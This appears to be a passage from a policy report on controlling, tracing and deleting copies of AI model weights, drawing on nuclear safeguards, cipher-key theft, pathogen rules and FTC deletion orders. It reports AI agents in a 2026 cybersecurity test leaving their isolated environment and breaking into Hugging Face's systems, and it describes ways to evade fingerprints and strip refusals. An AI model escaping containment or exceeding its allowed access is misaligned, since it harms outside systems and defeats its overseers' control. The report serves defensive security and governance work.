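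They were much less optimistic about the top of the scale, and in 2024 judged it infeasible to protect a model that interacts with the internet against the most capable attackers. The necessary measures might take around five years to develop and deploy. These include physical limits on the bandwidth between the weights and the outside world, completely isolated networks, and hardware that would run a whole model without ever releasing its weights, much as a security module uses a key without releasing it.

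In 2025, developers' published security goals mostly fell in the middle of RAND's scale. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework used RAND's levels directly. It recommended level 2 for a model that could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction, and level 4 for one that could fully automate AI research. Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 protections were meant to stop most non-state attackers. They were not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or state programmes aimed specifically at the company, so the goal was somewhat short of RAND's level 3. The EU's code of practice asks signatories to plan for both insiders and outsiders without state backing, which is closer to level 3.

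Outsiders can't easily tell which level any developer had actually reached by 2026, because a detailed account of its defences would also help attackers. An inspector would need access to test the defences and a duty to keep the results secret. Similarly, the IAEA and outside experts assess the security of the agency's own instruments before the agency authorises them for use.

### Attacks on the hardware and a leaking test environment

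Protected chips have already failed under physical attack. In October 2025, university researchers reported that they had used cheap equipment and physical access to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD servers. They recovered signing keys that software was using inside the protected area of AMD machines, and attestation keys from Intel machines. An attacker with those attestation keys can make an unprotected computer produce a valid attestation report. Both manufacturers regard such attacks as outside what the protection is designed to resist.

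That exclusion is reasonable for a company that rents space in someone else's data centre and mainly fears hackers or a curious administrator, because guards and locked rooms can keep most other people away from the hardware. It is a much bigger problem for an international regime, where the suspect may be the government that owns the building and can take as long as it likes with a chip. Scher and Thiergart assume opponents with the resources of a state, and doubt that existing AI chips are secure enough against them. They similarly note that someone who extracts the private key from a chip that reports its own location can make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

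A different kind of failure came to light in July 2026. During an OpenAI cybersecurity test, AI agents (programs in which a model decides on actions and carries them out on computers) left the environment meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

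This incident is evidence about how reliably a developer knows the state of its own containment. It is not in itself evidence of an escaped copy, because an agent can act on outside systems while the weights it runs on stay on the developer's servers. The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. An inspector who had asked OpenAI on 15 July whether the test environment was intact might have received a sincere but false answer. The incident also points to a danger that nuclear containment doesn't face, because a model that can find flaws in computer systems may find one in the system that confines it.

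### Keeping the weights in one monitored data centre

Scher and Thiergart are interested in monitoring every running copy of a model. An agreement might, for instance, let countries use a model only under certain safety rules, and nobody could verify compliance without knowing about all its copies. They describe a promising approach, which is to use strong security to keep the weights inside a data centre and then monitor that data centre closely. If the security holds, the model can be used only where inspectors can watch.

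The proposal leaves many details open, but nuclear practice suggests some of them. Inspectors could compare the building with its plans, seal unused network ports and cable ducts, place their own meters on the remaining lines, and put cameras on the racks and doors. People and equipment would pass through a few controlled entrances, where searches would be harder than at a nuclear plant because a drive emits no radiation and can be smaller than a finger. The simplest rule might be that no storage device leaves the building intact. Staff would destroy failed drives on site in front of a camera.

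Inspectors would also have to watch how people use the model, and a host government may not want foreigners to read its traffic. Confidential computing might help, because both sides could agree on a monitoring program and use attestation to confirm that it is the one running, without either side seeing the other's secrets. That brings back the doubts about the chips. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready, so inspectors who can visit a site and set up cameras depend less on perfect hardware. They also recommend interviews and programmes for whistleblowers, which can reveal things that no sensor on the building would pick up. (Monitoring the chips to account for all their use is a separate proposal, with its own difficulties.)

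The proposal suits future models much better than existing ones, because monitoring would have to begin before training produces anything worth stealing. A nuclear seal preserves what inspectors knew when they closed the container, and they can gain that knowledge at any time by measuring the contents. But if a developer moves a two-year-old model into the monitored building, inspectors cannot know who copied it in those two years. Monitoring would also have to cover the versions saved during training, since the last few may be almost as good as the finished model.

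### After a gap

The difference between plutonium and weights can be put in numbers. Suppose a seal breaks, and inspectors judge that there is a 10% chance that someone took the plutonium. They measure the stock again, using a test that would miss the loss 5% of the time and would give a false alarm 5% of the time. If the test finds nothing wrong, the chance that the plutonium is gone falls to

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.05}{0.10 \times 0.05 + 0.90 \times 0.95} \approx 0.6\%.$$

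Now suppose that the monitoring of a data centre fails for 20 minutes, long enough to send a terabyte over a fast connection, and that the inspectors again put the chance of a theft at 10%. They check the hash of every file, and every file passes. But the files were certain to pass whether or not someone had copied them, so the chance of a theft is

$$\frac{0.10 \times 1}{0.10 \times 1 + 0.90 \times 1} = 10\%.$$

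The doubts from successive gaps also add up. If each gap has an independent 1% chance of hiding a theft, and there is one gap a month, the chance that someone has a stolen copy after three years is $1 - 0.99^{36}$, or about 30%. For a plutonium store, each successful measurement brings the chance of an undetected theft back down to nearly zero.

The comparison slightly overstates what nuclear safeguards can do, since inspectors cannot re-measure a stock they aren't allowed to visit and cannot recover the lost history of Iran's centrifuges. It also slightly understates what can be done for weights. No later check of the original file helps, but other records from those 20 minutes may. If the cameras failed while an independent meter showed that almost nothing left the building over the network, the inspectors can rule out a transfer by that route. The security module's log may show that it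 released no keys. The IAEA uses two measures on a cask it can't easily open for the same reason, and it would be sensible to require at least two independent records of every route by which weights could leave.

Containment is still useful for weights, mainly to prevent copying, which it can do even when nobody is watching. If a meter fails for an hour but the file stays encrypted and the keys stay in their module, a thief who copies the file during that hour may be unable to use it. Inspectors then have grounds to initially estimate the chance of a theft at far below 10%.

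Strong containment also limits the number of ways the weights could leak. If the weights are in one building, with two outgoing lines and 50 authorised people, investigators who suspect a theft have a short list of routes and people to examine. A developer with copies at a dozen cloud companies may not be able to draw up such a list. A short list makes investigators more likely to identify a thief, which gives insiders a stronger reason not to try.

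With better containment, each of the 36 monthly gaps might have a 0.1% chance of hiding a theft, for a total of about 3.5% over three years. A government might accept that risk for a model that will soon be out of date, but it would probably want a lower risk for one that could help someone make a biological weapon.

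## How have other regimes controlled things that can be copied?

Governments already try to control things that a thief can copy while leaving the original in place, such as military cipher keys, dangerous pathogens and nuclear weapon designs. An American regulator has also ordered companies to delete whole AI models. An inventory is as weak against copying in these cases as it is for weights, so the authorities have had to rely on other controls.

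### Cipher keys

A cipher machine scrambles messages according to a key, a secret setting that sender and receiver share. An enemy may capture a machine, so the secrecy of the messages has to depend on the key. During the Cold War, American warships received many of their keys as printed lists or punched cards, typically with a new setting for each day.

The US military accounts for cryptographic key material much as a nuclear operator accounts for fuel assemblies. Each item has a short title, an edition and often a serial number, and a named custodian signs for it. Units report the most tightly controlled items to a central office by serial number. When a new watch comes on duty, its supervisor and a witness check every item, go through any open package page by page, and sign the inventory. The US Air Force's 1994 rules, *Communications Security (COMSEC)*, also cover the scheduled destruction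 of old material, with witnesses and written records.

A page check shows whether someone has torn out a page, but not whether someone has photographed one. When the custodian later destroys a photographed list on schedule, the destruction record is accurate even though a copy survives.

John Walker, a navy communications specialist, sold such copies to the Soviet Union for 17 years, according to ClearanceJobs' *Codename Wind Flyer* (2022), or 18, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *"On This Date in History" Calendar* (2024). He took the material himself at first, and later recruited his brother, his son and a friend, Jerry Whitworth. Whitworth photographed key lists and technical manuals for several cipher systems, leaving the originals in the inventory. For part of this time, Walker was a custodian of key material in Norfolk, so he was keeping the navy's records himself.

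In 1968, North Korea captured the USS Pueblo, an American spy ship with cipher machines on board. According to Station HYPO, a history blog, the National Security Agency modified one of the affected machines, the KW-7, and kept it in service. The agency assumed that daily key changes would keep the machine secure. That was reasonable only if the keys were secret, and Walker was selling them. He also sold the manual that the agency distributed to describe the modifications.

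The navy's accounts did not expose Walker. According to FBI Studies (2015), the case began in November 1984, when his estranged wife, Barbara, telephoned the FBI's Boston office. USNI News' *The Navy's Biggest Betrayal* (2014) reports Walker's claim that his spying might have continued without her. The buyer also had reason to keep quiet. The CIA's *Ultra and the Walker Case* compares the ring with Britain's breaking of German ciphers in the Second World War, which Britain worked hard to hide so that Germany would keep using the ciphers.

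Replacing keys routinely limits the harm from theft. Each daily key opens only that day's messages, so a thief who photographs one monthly list can read about 30 days of traffic. To read everything for 17 years, the Soviets would have needed about 6,200 daily keys for each system. Walker therefore had to keep stealing and delivering keys, and the FBI arrested him in May 1985 after he had dropped off a package of classified material. Once the navy knew about the theft, it could issue new keys, and the photographs would then open only old messages that the Soviets had recorded.

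Many military cryptographic keys are now electronic files. The US Marine Corps' *EKMS 1B* describes a system that automatically generates, distributes, accounts for and destroys them. So a working register of copyable files exists. But a copied key is normally useful only for a short time, while an AI developer's register would cover files that stay useful for years.

### Dangerous pathogens

A biologist can turn one vial of bacteria into many. The United States regulates laboratories that hold "select agents", which are pathogens and toxins that someone might use as weapons. The list of select agents had more than 80 entries in 2009. These laboratories have to keep an inventory of their long-term stocks that records where each agent is stored and the name of anyone who moves it.

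The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009), a study by a body that advises the American government, recommended that regulators stop requiring laboratories to count vials of living organisms. A thief could start a new culture with a single microorganism, and could grow large volumes of it within hours or a day. If a bacterium divides every 30 minutes and never runs out of nutrients, it has

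$$2^{48} \approx 280 \text{ trillion}$$

descendants after 24 hours. In the terms of a material balance, the loss $L$ isn't quite zero, but it is far too small for anyone to measure. The number of vials stays the same. The council concluded that counting them was unreliable and counterproductive because it gave "a false sense of security".

The council still thought laboratories should record amounts when they send an agent to another site, and should keep measuring their stocks of toxins, which are poisons that cannot reproduce. So the accounting rules for substances on the same list would depend on whether a thief could multiply them.

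For living organisms, the council wanted laboratories to record which agents they have, where they keep them, who has access and when, and what the material is for. It wanted these records to cover cultures in daily use and infected animals as well as frozen stocks. Everyone with access already had to pass a government check against criminal, immigration and terrorist databases. The council recommended keeping this check, making the appeal process fairer, and encouraging a culture of trust and responsibility among laboratory staff.

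The council was less enthusiastic about requiring two people to be present, as is done to guard nuclear weapons. The directors of the major American high-containment laboratories argued that this rule could make work there less safe, and they preferred video monitoring. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that neither measure was effective in the way laboratories then used it. Even an attentive colleague might miss the theft of a minute amount. The council supported a rule against working alone where a risk assessment showed the need, but mainly for safety. For security, it preferred entry and exit logs and electronic identity cards.

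This advice applies well to AI models. A register would mainly track who could have made a copy, rather than how many copies exist. But access records don't show whether someone made a copy. In a log, Walker's visits to the safe would have looked like routine, authorised work. Such records help more once investigators have another reason for suspicion, because they provide a list of names.

Weights are easier to guard than bacteria in one way. A thief needs only a single cell of a pathogen but must copy most of a terabyte to steal a large model, and a computer can log every read of the file and the amount of data read.

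The difficulty of using a stolen pathogen also provides some safety. The council describes pathogens as easy and fairly cheap to produce, and many occur in nature, but making an effective weapon from one is harder. In 1993 the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax bacteria from a building in Tokyo and made nobody seriously ill, partly because it had grown a vaccine strain. The council therefore wanted the closest scrutiny for the most dangerous agents and for facilities with equipment that could turn them into weapons.

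### Nuclear weapon designs

The nuclear regime has also had trouble with copied files. Friedrich Tinner and his sons Urs and Marco were Swiss engineers in the smuggling network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, the father of Pakistan's atomic bomb. The network supplied the nuclear programmes of Libya, Iran and North Korea. The Tinners later helped the CIA break it up.

In 2006, Swiss investigators found blueprints for a nuclear weapon on the family's computers. A draft report by a former UN arms inspector said the drawings included essential details of a device compact enough for a ballistic missile (HeraldNet, *Smugglers had design for nuke*). IAEA officials would neither confirm nor deny that this design existed (HeraldNet, *Smugglers had design for advanced warhead, report says*), but the Swiss government confirmed that the seized papers included detailed plans for an atomic bomb (Swissinfo, *Government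 confirms nuclear papers destroyed*).

The Swiss cabinet secretly ordered most of the evidence in the Tinner case destroyed, and the IAEA oversaw the destruction of the weapon-design material in November 2007. In *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case*, Albright and Rietz put the total at about 500 gigabytes, in some 900,000 files from more than 80 drives. A trillion-parameter model stored at four bits per parameter is about the same size.

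The cabinet's stated reason was that the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow Switzerland to keep such plans. But Albright and Rietz, who attended the later trial, say the cabinet was under American pressure and hoped the prosecution would collapse without the evidence, which would have kept the CIA's activities out of court. According to Swissinfo's *Ministers refuse to release nuclear-bomb file*, the IAEA said Switzerland could store the documents safely.

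At the end of 2008, the federal prosecutor's office found copies of the destroyed files in its own archives, including 58 pages on how to make nuclear weapons, according to Swissinfo's *Authorities destroy copies of Tinner files*. Accounts differ on why these copies existed. Swissinfo's earlier article says the cabinet had copies made before the destruction, whereas Albright and Rietz say the destruction order was so secret that officials couldn't search the government properly and missed some records. Switzerland had also shared evidence with other governments, foreign advisers and the IAEA, and the cabinet had no power to destroy what they held.

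Prosecutors rebuilt their case from the surviving copies, and the three Tinners pleaded guilty in 2012. After the judgments became final, the authorities destroyed the remaining Swiss copies under IAEA supervision, except for a few uranium enrichment documents, which went to the IAEA at its request (TagesWoche's *Authorities destroy copies of Tinner files*).

IAEA staff could watch someone destroy a particular drive, but they could not confirm that it held the last copy. The arms inspector's draft report warned that the smugglers might have shared the plans with any number of countries or groups. Albright and Rietz mention a suspicion that the Tinners still had secret weapon and centrifuge designs. No public evidence shows who, if anyone, has a copy. But a foreign inspector could hardly rule out copies elsewhere if a government could overlook copies in its own archives.

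Safeguards accounts cover only nuclear material, so they do not include blueprints. The treaty restricts help with weapons, which can include information, but neither it nor the additional protocol provides a running inventory of designs. The IAEA came closest to tracking a design with a simpler warhead design that investigators found in Libya after it gave up its weapons programme in 2003. According to the Institute for Science and International Security (2008), that design went under IAEA seal and then to Washington for safekeeping. A seal works for a box of papers, but it gives no assurance about copies made earlier.

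The regime can tolerate this gap because a design is useless without plutonium or highly enriched uranium. That protection is weaker against a state that already has the material. North Korea had plutonium, for example, and a tested design for a small warhead might have saved it years of work.

### Orders to delete AI models

The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, has ordered several companies to delete models they built with improperly obtained data, so that they do not profit from the data. Mintz's *Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2024) traces the practice to a 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested data from Facebook users.

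The best-documented case is Everalbum, whose app Ever stored people's photographs. The FTC alleged that the company had used some of them to train face-recognition software without proper consent. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, a settlement announced in January 2021, gave Everalbum 90 days to delete any model it had developed even partly with users' face data. As proof, the company had to send a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury, that it had done so.

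A further sworn report was due after a year. The FTC could also demand more reports and records at ten days' notice, interview employees who agreed to it, and pose as a customer. It did not ask for a list of copies or set a technical test to show that the files were gone. The company could keep anything that another law or a court required it to preserve, as long as it told the FTC. (The Swiss cabinet ran into a similar conflict, because the prosecutors needed as evidence the files it wanted to destroy.)

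Everalbum, by then renamed Paravision, filed its report in 2022. The report's only comment on deletion was that the company had submitted the required statements on time. This is better evidence that the company swore to the destruction of its algorithms than that the destruction took place, though Mintz takes the report as a demonstration that FTC orders have led to the destruction of algorithms. The sworn claim is probably true, since a false one could lead to prosecution, and Paravision says it trained the products it now sells on other data.

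Mintz lists later orders against WW International (formerly Weight Watchers) and its subsidiary Kurbo, the education company Edmodo, and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. Rite Aid had used face recognition to look for shoplifters and, according to the FTC, had wrongly flagged customers. It had to delete the photographs and any models derived from them, and tell third parties that had received them to do the same. This extended the order to copies outside the company, but Rite Aid could only pass on the instruction and could not check that it was followed.

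A sworn statement covers every copy that the company knows about, while a technical test can at best show that one device no longer holds a file. Sworn statements work reasonably well for the FTC because the companies are under American law and sell their products openly. Everalbum would have gained little from a secret model that it could not sell, and any employee who knew of it could have reported it. An intelligence service could get the full benefit of a stolen frontier model in secret, and no American court could punish it for a false statement.

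The orders may also become less common. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the US government told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change any that "unduly burden AI innovation", as Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation* reports. Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies* notes that a more recent settlement with the dating companies OkCupid and Match Group did not require them to delete any data.

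### Which of these limits apply to weights?

A stolen encryption key stops being useful when the people who own the messages switch to a new one. A developer cannot make a stolen model useless this way. Even if it retires its own copy and releases a better model, the stolen copy will answer questions exactly as before. Retirement does help against one kind of misuse. Someone who has a model's weights can use them to find prompts that get around its refusals, then try those prompts on the developer's public service. Many of them may stop working there once the developer retires that model.

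Weights lose relative value as newer models appear. If the best published models are a year behind the best secret ones, a thief's advantage over the general public lasts about a year. How much this helps depends on the use. A model that finds software flaws becomes less dangerous as defenders repair those flaws. But a model that can guide someone through making a biological weapon can give the same guidance five years later, when many other people may also have such a model. An outdated model may therefore still be dangerous, unlike an expired encryption key, which doesn't threaten new messages.

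Model weights also take less skill to use than pathogens. Many engineers know how to run large models, and anyone can practise on published ones. The first person to get a stolen model working can write instructions for others, or package the software so that they need little skill. A model might also reduce the skill that other weapons require, if it can guide a beginner through the difficult steps.

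The closest parallel is that a bomb design is useless without fissile material, just as weights are useless without computers. This limit is much looser for weights, though. Nobody can legally buy enough plutonium for a bomb on the open market, but a company can rent a dozen AI chips by the hour. Each additional bomb also requires several kilograms of new material, while the same chips can run a stolen model day after day.

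## Can an escaped copy be found, traced or destroyed?

After a copy of the weights leaves controlled custody, a government may want to find it, prove where it came from and get it deleted. Nuclear inspectors do a similar search when they look for material that states never declared. They rely heavily on traces that nuclear work leaves behind, but a stored file leaves almost none.

### How inspectors exposed Iraq's programme

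Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre twice a year, where the declared facilities took up little more than a quarter of the site. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) describes what happened after the war, when the UN Security Council authorised the agency to inspect any known or suspected nuclear site in the country.

The first inspection team arrived in Iraq in May 1991. It found signs of burned records and bombed buildings stripped of equipment. At a site called Tarmiya, it noticed a huge electrical load and many identical distribution cabinets, which didn't fit Iraq's claim that the site made transformers. Reconnaissance photographs then showed that Iraqis had dug up disc-shaped objects near Tuwaitha as soon as the team left. These turned out to be magnets from calutrons, which enrich uranium by separating its isotopes in a magnetic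 field.

The next team followed the magnets to a military camp, where the Iraqis refused to let it in. Two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving through a rear exit. Two others drove after the convoy, found nearly a hundred vehicles loaded with the equipment, and photographed them. In July, Iraq declared three enrichment methods and nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported.

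Inspectors had also wiped dust off equipment and sent the samples to laboratories. *Key Tools for Nuclear Inspections* (IAEA Bulletin, 2002) reports that analysts found uranium that matched none of the declared material, including some so depleted that only the electromagnetic method could have produced it. The article credits these samples and further inspections with prompting Iraq's disclosure, while Thorne's account gives more weight to the photographs and the chase. Both kinds of evidence probably mattered.

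The IAEA introduced environmental sampling as a regular inspection measure in 1996. It works because even a well-sealed nuclear plant releases a little of its material. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and laboratory instruments can then detect uranium and plutonium in amounts below a trillionth of a gram (Dixit, 2016, *Swipe check*). Soil and water samples from farther away are less useful because the traces there are much weaker, so inspectors also need access to buildings.

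According to PNNL, an American national laboratory, some of the measures that followed Iraq fitted within existing agreements, but others required the additional protocol of 1997. Dillon, a consultant who used to work at the IAEA, notes that even the protocol gives inspectors considerably less access and less choice of methods than they had in Iraq.

### South Africa's past production

South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, after running an enrichment plant outside safeguards for years. It declared its stock of nuclear material that October. Inspectors could measure the stock, but they also had to find out whether it was everything the plant had made.

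They began with a balance of the uranium-235, which the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) describes. An enrichment plant splits its uranium into an enriched product and a depleted remainder, and all the uranium-235 that went in has to be in one or the other:

$$F x_F = P x_P + W x_W$$

$F$, $P$ and $W$ are the masses of uranium in the feed, the product and the depleted remainder, and each $x$ is the share of uranium-235 in the corresponding material. If inspectors know the feed and the remainder, they can calculate how much uranium-235 the product should contain and compare that with the declaration.

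The result showed an apparent discrepancy. The plant had measured its enriched uranium properly, but it had no formal programme for measuring depleted uranium, which it considered of little value. In an invented example, a plant takes in 100 tonnes of natural uranium containing 711 kg of uranium-235, and records 99.5 tonnes of depleted uranium at 0.30% uranium-235. If the true figure is 0.28%, the depleted uranium contains about 20 kg less uranium-235 than the records show. Those 20 kg, or 0.8 significant quantities, could be in highly enriched uranium that the plant never declared.

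The team therefore also checked the declared output against operating logs, records of which parts of the plant had been running, and electricity consumption since 1980, and found them consistent. Safeguards agreements require states to keep records for only five years, but many of these records went back to the mid-1970s. The team found no evidence that the declared inventory was incomplete.

In March 1993, South Africa's president announced that the country had built nuclear weapons and given them up. It had completed six and part of a seventh. South Africa had melted down the uranium and returned it to its civilian stock before the safeguards agreement took effect, so the announcement didn't contradict the team's finding about the material. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) reports that, after examining many thousands of records, the team had substantially reduced the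 discrepancy for the plant that made the highly enriched uranium. The team considered the declared amount consistent with what the plant could have produced.

South Africa had destroyed most of the programme's classified documents by the day before the announcement. Inspectors could examine the remaining records and components, but they could not use a balance equation to check whether someone had kept a copy of a document.

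### What could reveal a stored copy?

Methods like those used in South Africa could help inspectors check which models a developer has trained. If the electricity and chip records show far more computing than the declared training runs needed, there may be an undeclared model. The same records would not reveal copying, because copying uses so little electricity. A drive that draws 10 watts and reads a terabyte in 1,000 seconds uses about 3 watt-hours, less than a phone battery holds.

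Model weights also leave no equivalent of the dust on Iraq's equipment. A copy on an unplugged drive emits no signal, and a memory card the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte. Inspectors may find fragments or logs on a computer that once held the file, but they first have to know which computer to seize, much as they had to get into a building in Iraq before they could wipe its surfaces. For that, they would depend mostly on informants, intercepted messages and other intelligence.

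A copy becomes easier to find when its holder runs it, offers it to others or publishes it. Running a large model takes chips and electricity, which might lead inspectors to an undeclared data centre. The developer, however, cannot see the copy being used. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that people can run open-weight models on their own hardware, where it is harder for others to know how they use them. It would be just as hard to know how a thief used a stolen closed model.

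Offering the model to others puts the thief at greater risk of detection than using it privately. A buyer will want some proof that the file is real, and investigators can pose as buyers. If the thief sells access over the internet instead, investigators can become customers and question the model. Publication is the easiest to detect, but by the time investigators notice it, many other people may have the file. A spy agency that uses the model only on its own machines may never do anything that outsiders can connect to the theft.

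### Fingerprints

Once investigators have a suspicious model, they need to show where it came from. A hash identifies only an exact copy, so they use a fingerprint. This is a measurement that should stay nearly the same when someone modifies a model but should differ between models trained independently.

If investigators have the suspect's weights, they can compare these directly with the original's. They can also give both models the same prompts and compare the numbers that the models compute internally. If $u$ and $v$ are lists of numbers from the two models, a common measure of how similar they are is

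$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}.$$

This is 1 if the lists have the same pattern and usually close to 0 if they are unrelated.

*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) applies this to refusals. The fingerprint is the average difference between a model's internal numbers on harmful requests and on harmless ones. The tests covered 7 base models, with 2 to 70 billion parameters, and 76 models that other people had derived from them. Derived models matched their base model most closely after quantisation, which compresses the weights. The match was weaker for models with add-on files, weaker still after further training, and weakest for merged models, which combine the weights of several models. A thief who quantised a stolen model to make it easier to move would therefore probably not hide its origin from this test. But many thieves would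 want to remove the refusals, which could alter the pattern the test measures. The paper treats attacks on a model's safety training as a separate vulnerability.

Other fingerprints don't depend on refusals. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) compares several of them after common modifications. Two methods that compare weights directly, PCS and ICS, gave clearly lower similarity scores for some models after further training. Scores from TrFP, the method the paper proposes, stayed close to 1 for all of those models and were also stable after pruning, which removes parts of a model.

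A high score for related models is useful only if unrelated models score low. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, lists a low rate of matches with unrelated models as a separate requirement. Suppose investigators scan 10,000 published models, one of which derives from the stolen file. If their test detects 99% of derivatives and wrongly matches 1% of other models, they should expect about 100 false matches and at most one correct match. Any given match therefore has only about a 1% chance of being correct. This makes a fingerprint much better for testing a model that investigators already suspect than for searching the whole internet.

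Investigators may be able to question a suspected copy but not examine its weights. A developer can prepare for this by training its model to give a particular, otherwise unlikely answer to a secret trigger. The fingerprint success rate is the share of triggers that still produce the planted answer. In *FPEdit* (2025), the rate stayed nearly perfect after quantisation to 8 and 4 bits. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) tested fingerprinted models after further training on a general dataset and a medical one, and most kept their fingerprints.

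How well fingerprinting works depends on the method and on what the thief does to the model. *CTCC* (2025) reports that a rival method, ProFlingo, held up better under merging and further training than under pruning. *EverTracer* (2025) reports that, in tests of four ways of merging models, its own fingerprint held up better than others. Someone who runs a stolen model as a service can also interfere with detection without changing the weights, for example by adding hidden instructions to every request. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) tests such instructions, including one that tells the model to answer only in English.

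These results are encouraging, but most come from the people who designed the methods, and the modifications tested are mostly ones that ordinary users make. An intelligence agency that had read the papers could search for planted answers, train the model for much longer, or distil it into a new model with entirely different weights. A clear match with a secret planted answer is still strong evidence that a model is stolen, but the absence of a match is only weak evidence that it isn't.

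### What nuclear forensics can do that fingerprints can't

Nuclear material carries evidence of its own history. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241, which builds up after someone purifies the plutonium. If $R$ is the ratio of americium-241 to the remaining plutonium-241, and the purification removed all the americium, the time since then is approximately

$$t = \frac{14.35}{\ln 2} \ln(1 + R) \text{ years.}$$

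A ratio of 0.1 indicates an age of about two years. According to the IAEA Bulletin, this kind of dating helps inspectors detect whether someone has recently separated plutonium at a plant that is supposed to be shut down.

Weights do not age, so a copy made this morning can be identical to one made last year, and file timestamps are easy to change. Investigators can sometimes work out the earliest possible date of a theft, because nobody can steal a version before the developer has trained it. If a developer updates its model every month and keeps the old versions, a match with the March version means the theft happened in March or later.

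Plutonium is also harder to disguise than a model. A thief can change its isotopic mix by blending it with other plutonium, but any other method takes a reactor or an enrichment plant. Altering every number in a model file takes only an ordinary computer.

### Marks for each recipient

A fingerprint that is the same in every copy can show which model someone stole, but not whose copy it was. To help identify the recipient, a developer can give each one a slightly different version. If it plants ten secret questions, each with two possible answers, there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations, enough to give each of a thousand customers or data centres its own. The marked files also have different hashes, so a register can list each recipient's copy separately.

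Recipients can defeat a simple mark by working together. Two of them can compare their files and average the numbers that differ, which may blur both marks. Mathematicians have designed codes that still identify at least one member of such a group, but the code's length must grow roughly with the square of the number of people who cooperate. A mark also doesn't help trace a copy if the thief takes an unmarked original from the developer's servers.

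In late January 2024, an anonymous user posted a 70-billion-parameter model called "Miqu" on Hugging Face. Users soon noticed that it used the same prompt format as models from the French company Mistral AI and gave answers much like those of Mistral Medium, which Mistral offered only as a service. Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that it was an old Mistral model. He said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a "quantised (and watermarked)" version of it.

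Mensch did not explain how Mistral had identified the customer. The watermark may have identified them, or only confirmed what Mistral had learned in another way. Mensch also said that Mistral had built the model by retraining Meta's Llama 2, whose weights were public. A fingerprint test that recognised only the original base model would have traced Miqu to Meta, as it would have traced thousands of legitimate models.

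Knowing the source did not help recover the model. Users converted the compressed files to a 16-bit format that is easier to modify, and merged them into new models. Mensch didn't publicly demand the files' removal, and suggested on the Hugging Face page that the poster might consider attribution. This was reasonable for a company with newer models to sell. A government that had lost a model capable of helping with biological weapons would have wanted every copy removed, which the watermark couldn't have achieved.

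### Proving that a device is empty

If investigators find a device with a stolen copy, the simplest way to destroy the copy is to shred the device. A holder who wants to keep expensive hardware has to prove that it no longer contains the weights. Deletion orders have mostly relied on the holder's word, but a technical proof is possible for a known device.

The inspector fills the device with random data, which can't be compressed, so there is no room left for anything else. Suppose a drive holds 2 terabytes and its owner secretly keeps a 0.5-terabyte copy of a model. The drive then has room for only 75% of the random data. The inspector asks for blocks from randomly chosen places. If a share $f$ of the random data is missing, the chance that the drive can supply all $q$ requested blocks is

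$$(1 - f)^q.$$

With $f = 0.25$ and 100 blocks, the chance that the drive passes is about 3 in 10 trillion. A smaller hidden file is harder to detect. If the owner keeps only a 10-gigabyte add-on, $f$ is 0.005, and the drive passes a test of 100 blocks 61% of the time and a test of 1,000 blocks 0.7% of the time. The inspector can detect a file this small with the same random-number hash check used for registered files, which the drive fails if even one block is missing.

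As in that check, the inspector has to disconnect the device first. The inspector also has to know how much memory the device really has, which can be hard to determine because solid-state drives contain spare memory that the computer normally can't see, and a dishonest owner could add a hidden chip. Filling 2 terabytes at one gigabyte per second takes about 33 minutes, so time is not a serious obstacle for one drive.

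Even a perfect test applies only to the device in front of the inspector. If the owner copied the weights to another drive the day before, the inspected drive will correctly pass, but the other copy will remain. Destroying the key to an encrypted file doesn't solve this problem either, because someone may have copied the key.

### LLaMA and the limits of takedowns

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, on 24 February 2023. It gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the files on the forum 4chan. People who download a file through BitTorrent also send pieces of it to one another, so no central server holds the only copy.

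Meta sent takedown requests to websites under American copyright law. GitHub, a site for sharing software, removed a page with a program that downloaded the files. The takedowns made LLaMA a little harder to find, but they did not affect existing copies or the BitTorrent network. In the second week of March, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published software that could run the smallest LLaMA model on a laptop after quantising it to 4 bits. In July, Meta published the weights of LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to use, so it had little reason to keep pursuing the old copies.

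If all the approved researchers received identical copies of the weights, Meta could not have identified the source of the leak from the files. Marking each recipient's copy might have helped Meta trace the leak, but it would not have reduced the number of copies.

That number can become very large for a popular model. In September 2025, the Chinese company Alibaba reported more than 600 million downloads of its Qwen family of open-weight models and more than 170,000 derivative models. These figures don't measure how many people hold a copy. A company's servers may download the same model each time they start, and Hugging Face typically counts requests for a small configuration file, which someone may fetch without the weights. A single download may also lead to many copies if its owner passes the file on. The number of holders of any one model is therefore unknown.

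Derivatives make a recall harder still, because they can keep most of the original model's abilities after every exact copy is gone. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face by searching for "abliterated", a term for models whose refusals have been removed. Many of these are probably versions of the same few models in different sizes and formats, but a recall would still have to deal with each one separately.

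### The chance that no copy survives

Suppose that $N$ people hold a stolen model, and that each of them independently deletes every copy with probability $p$. The chance that no copy survives is

$$p^N.$$

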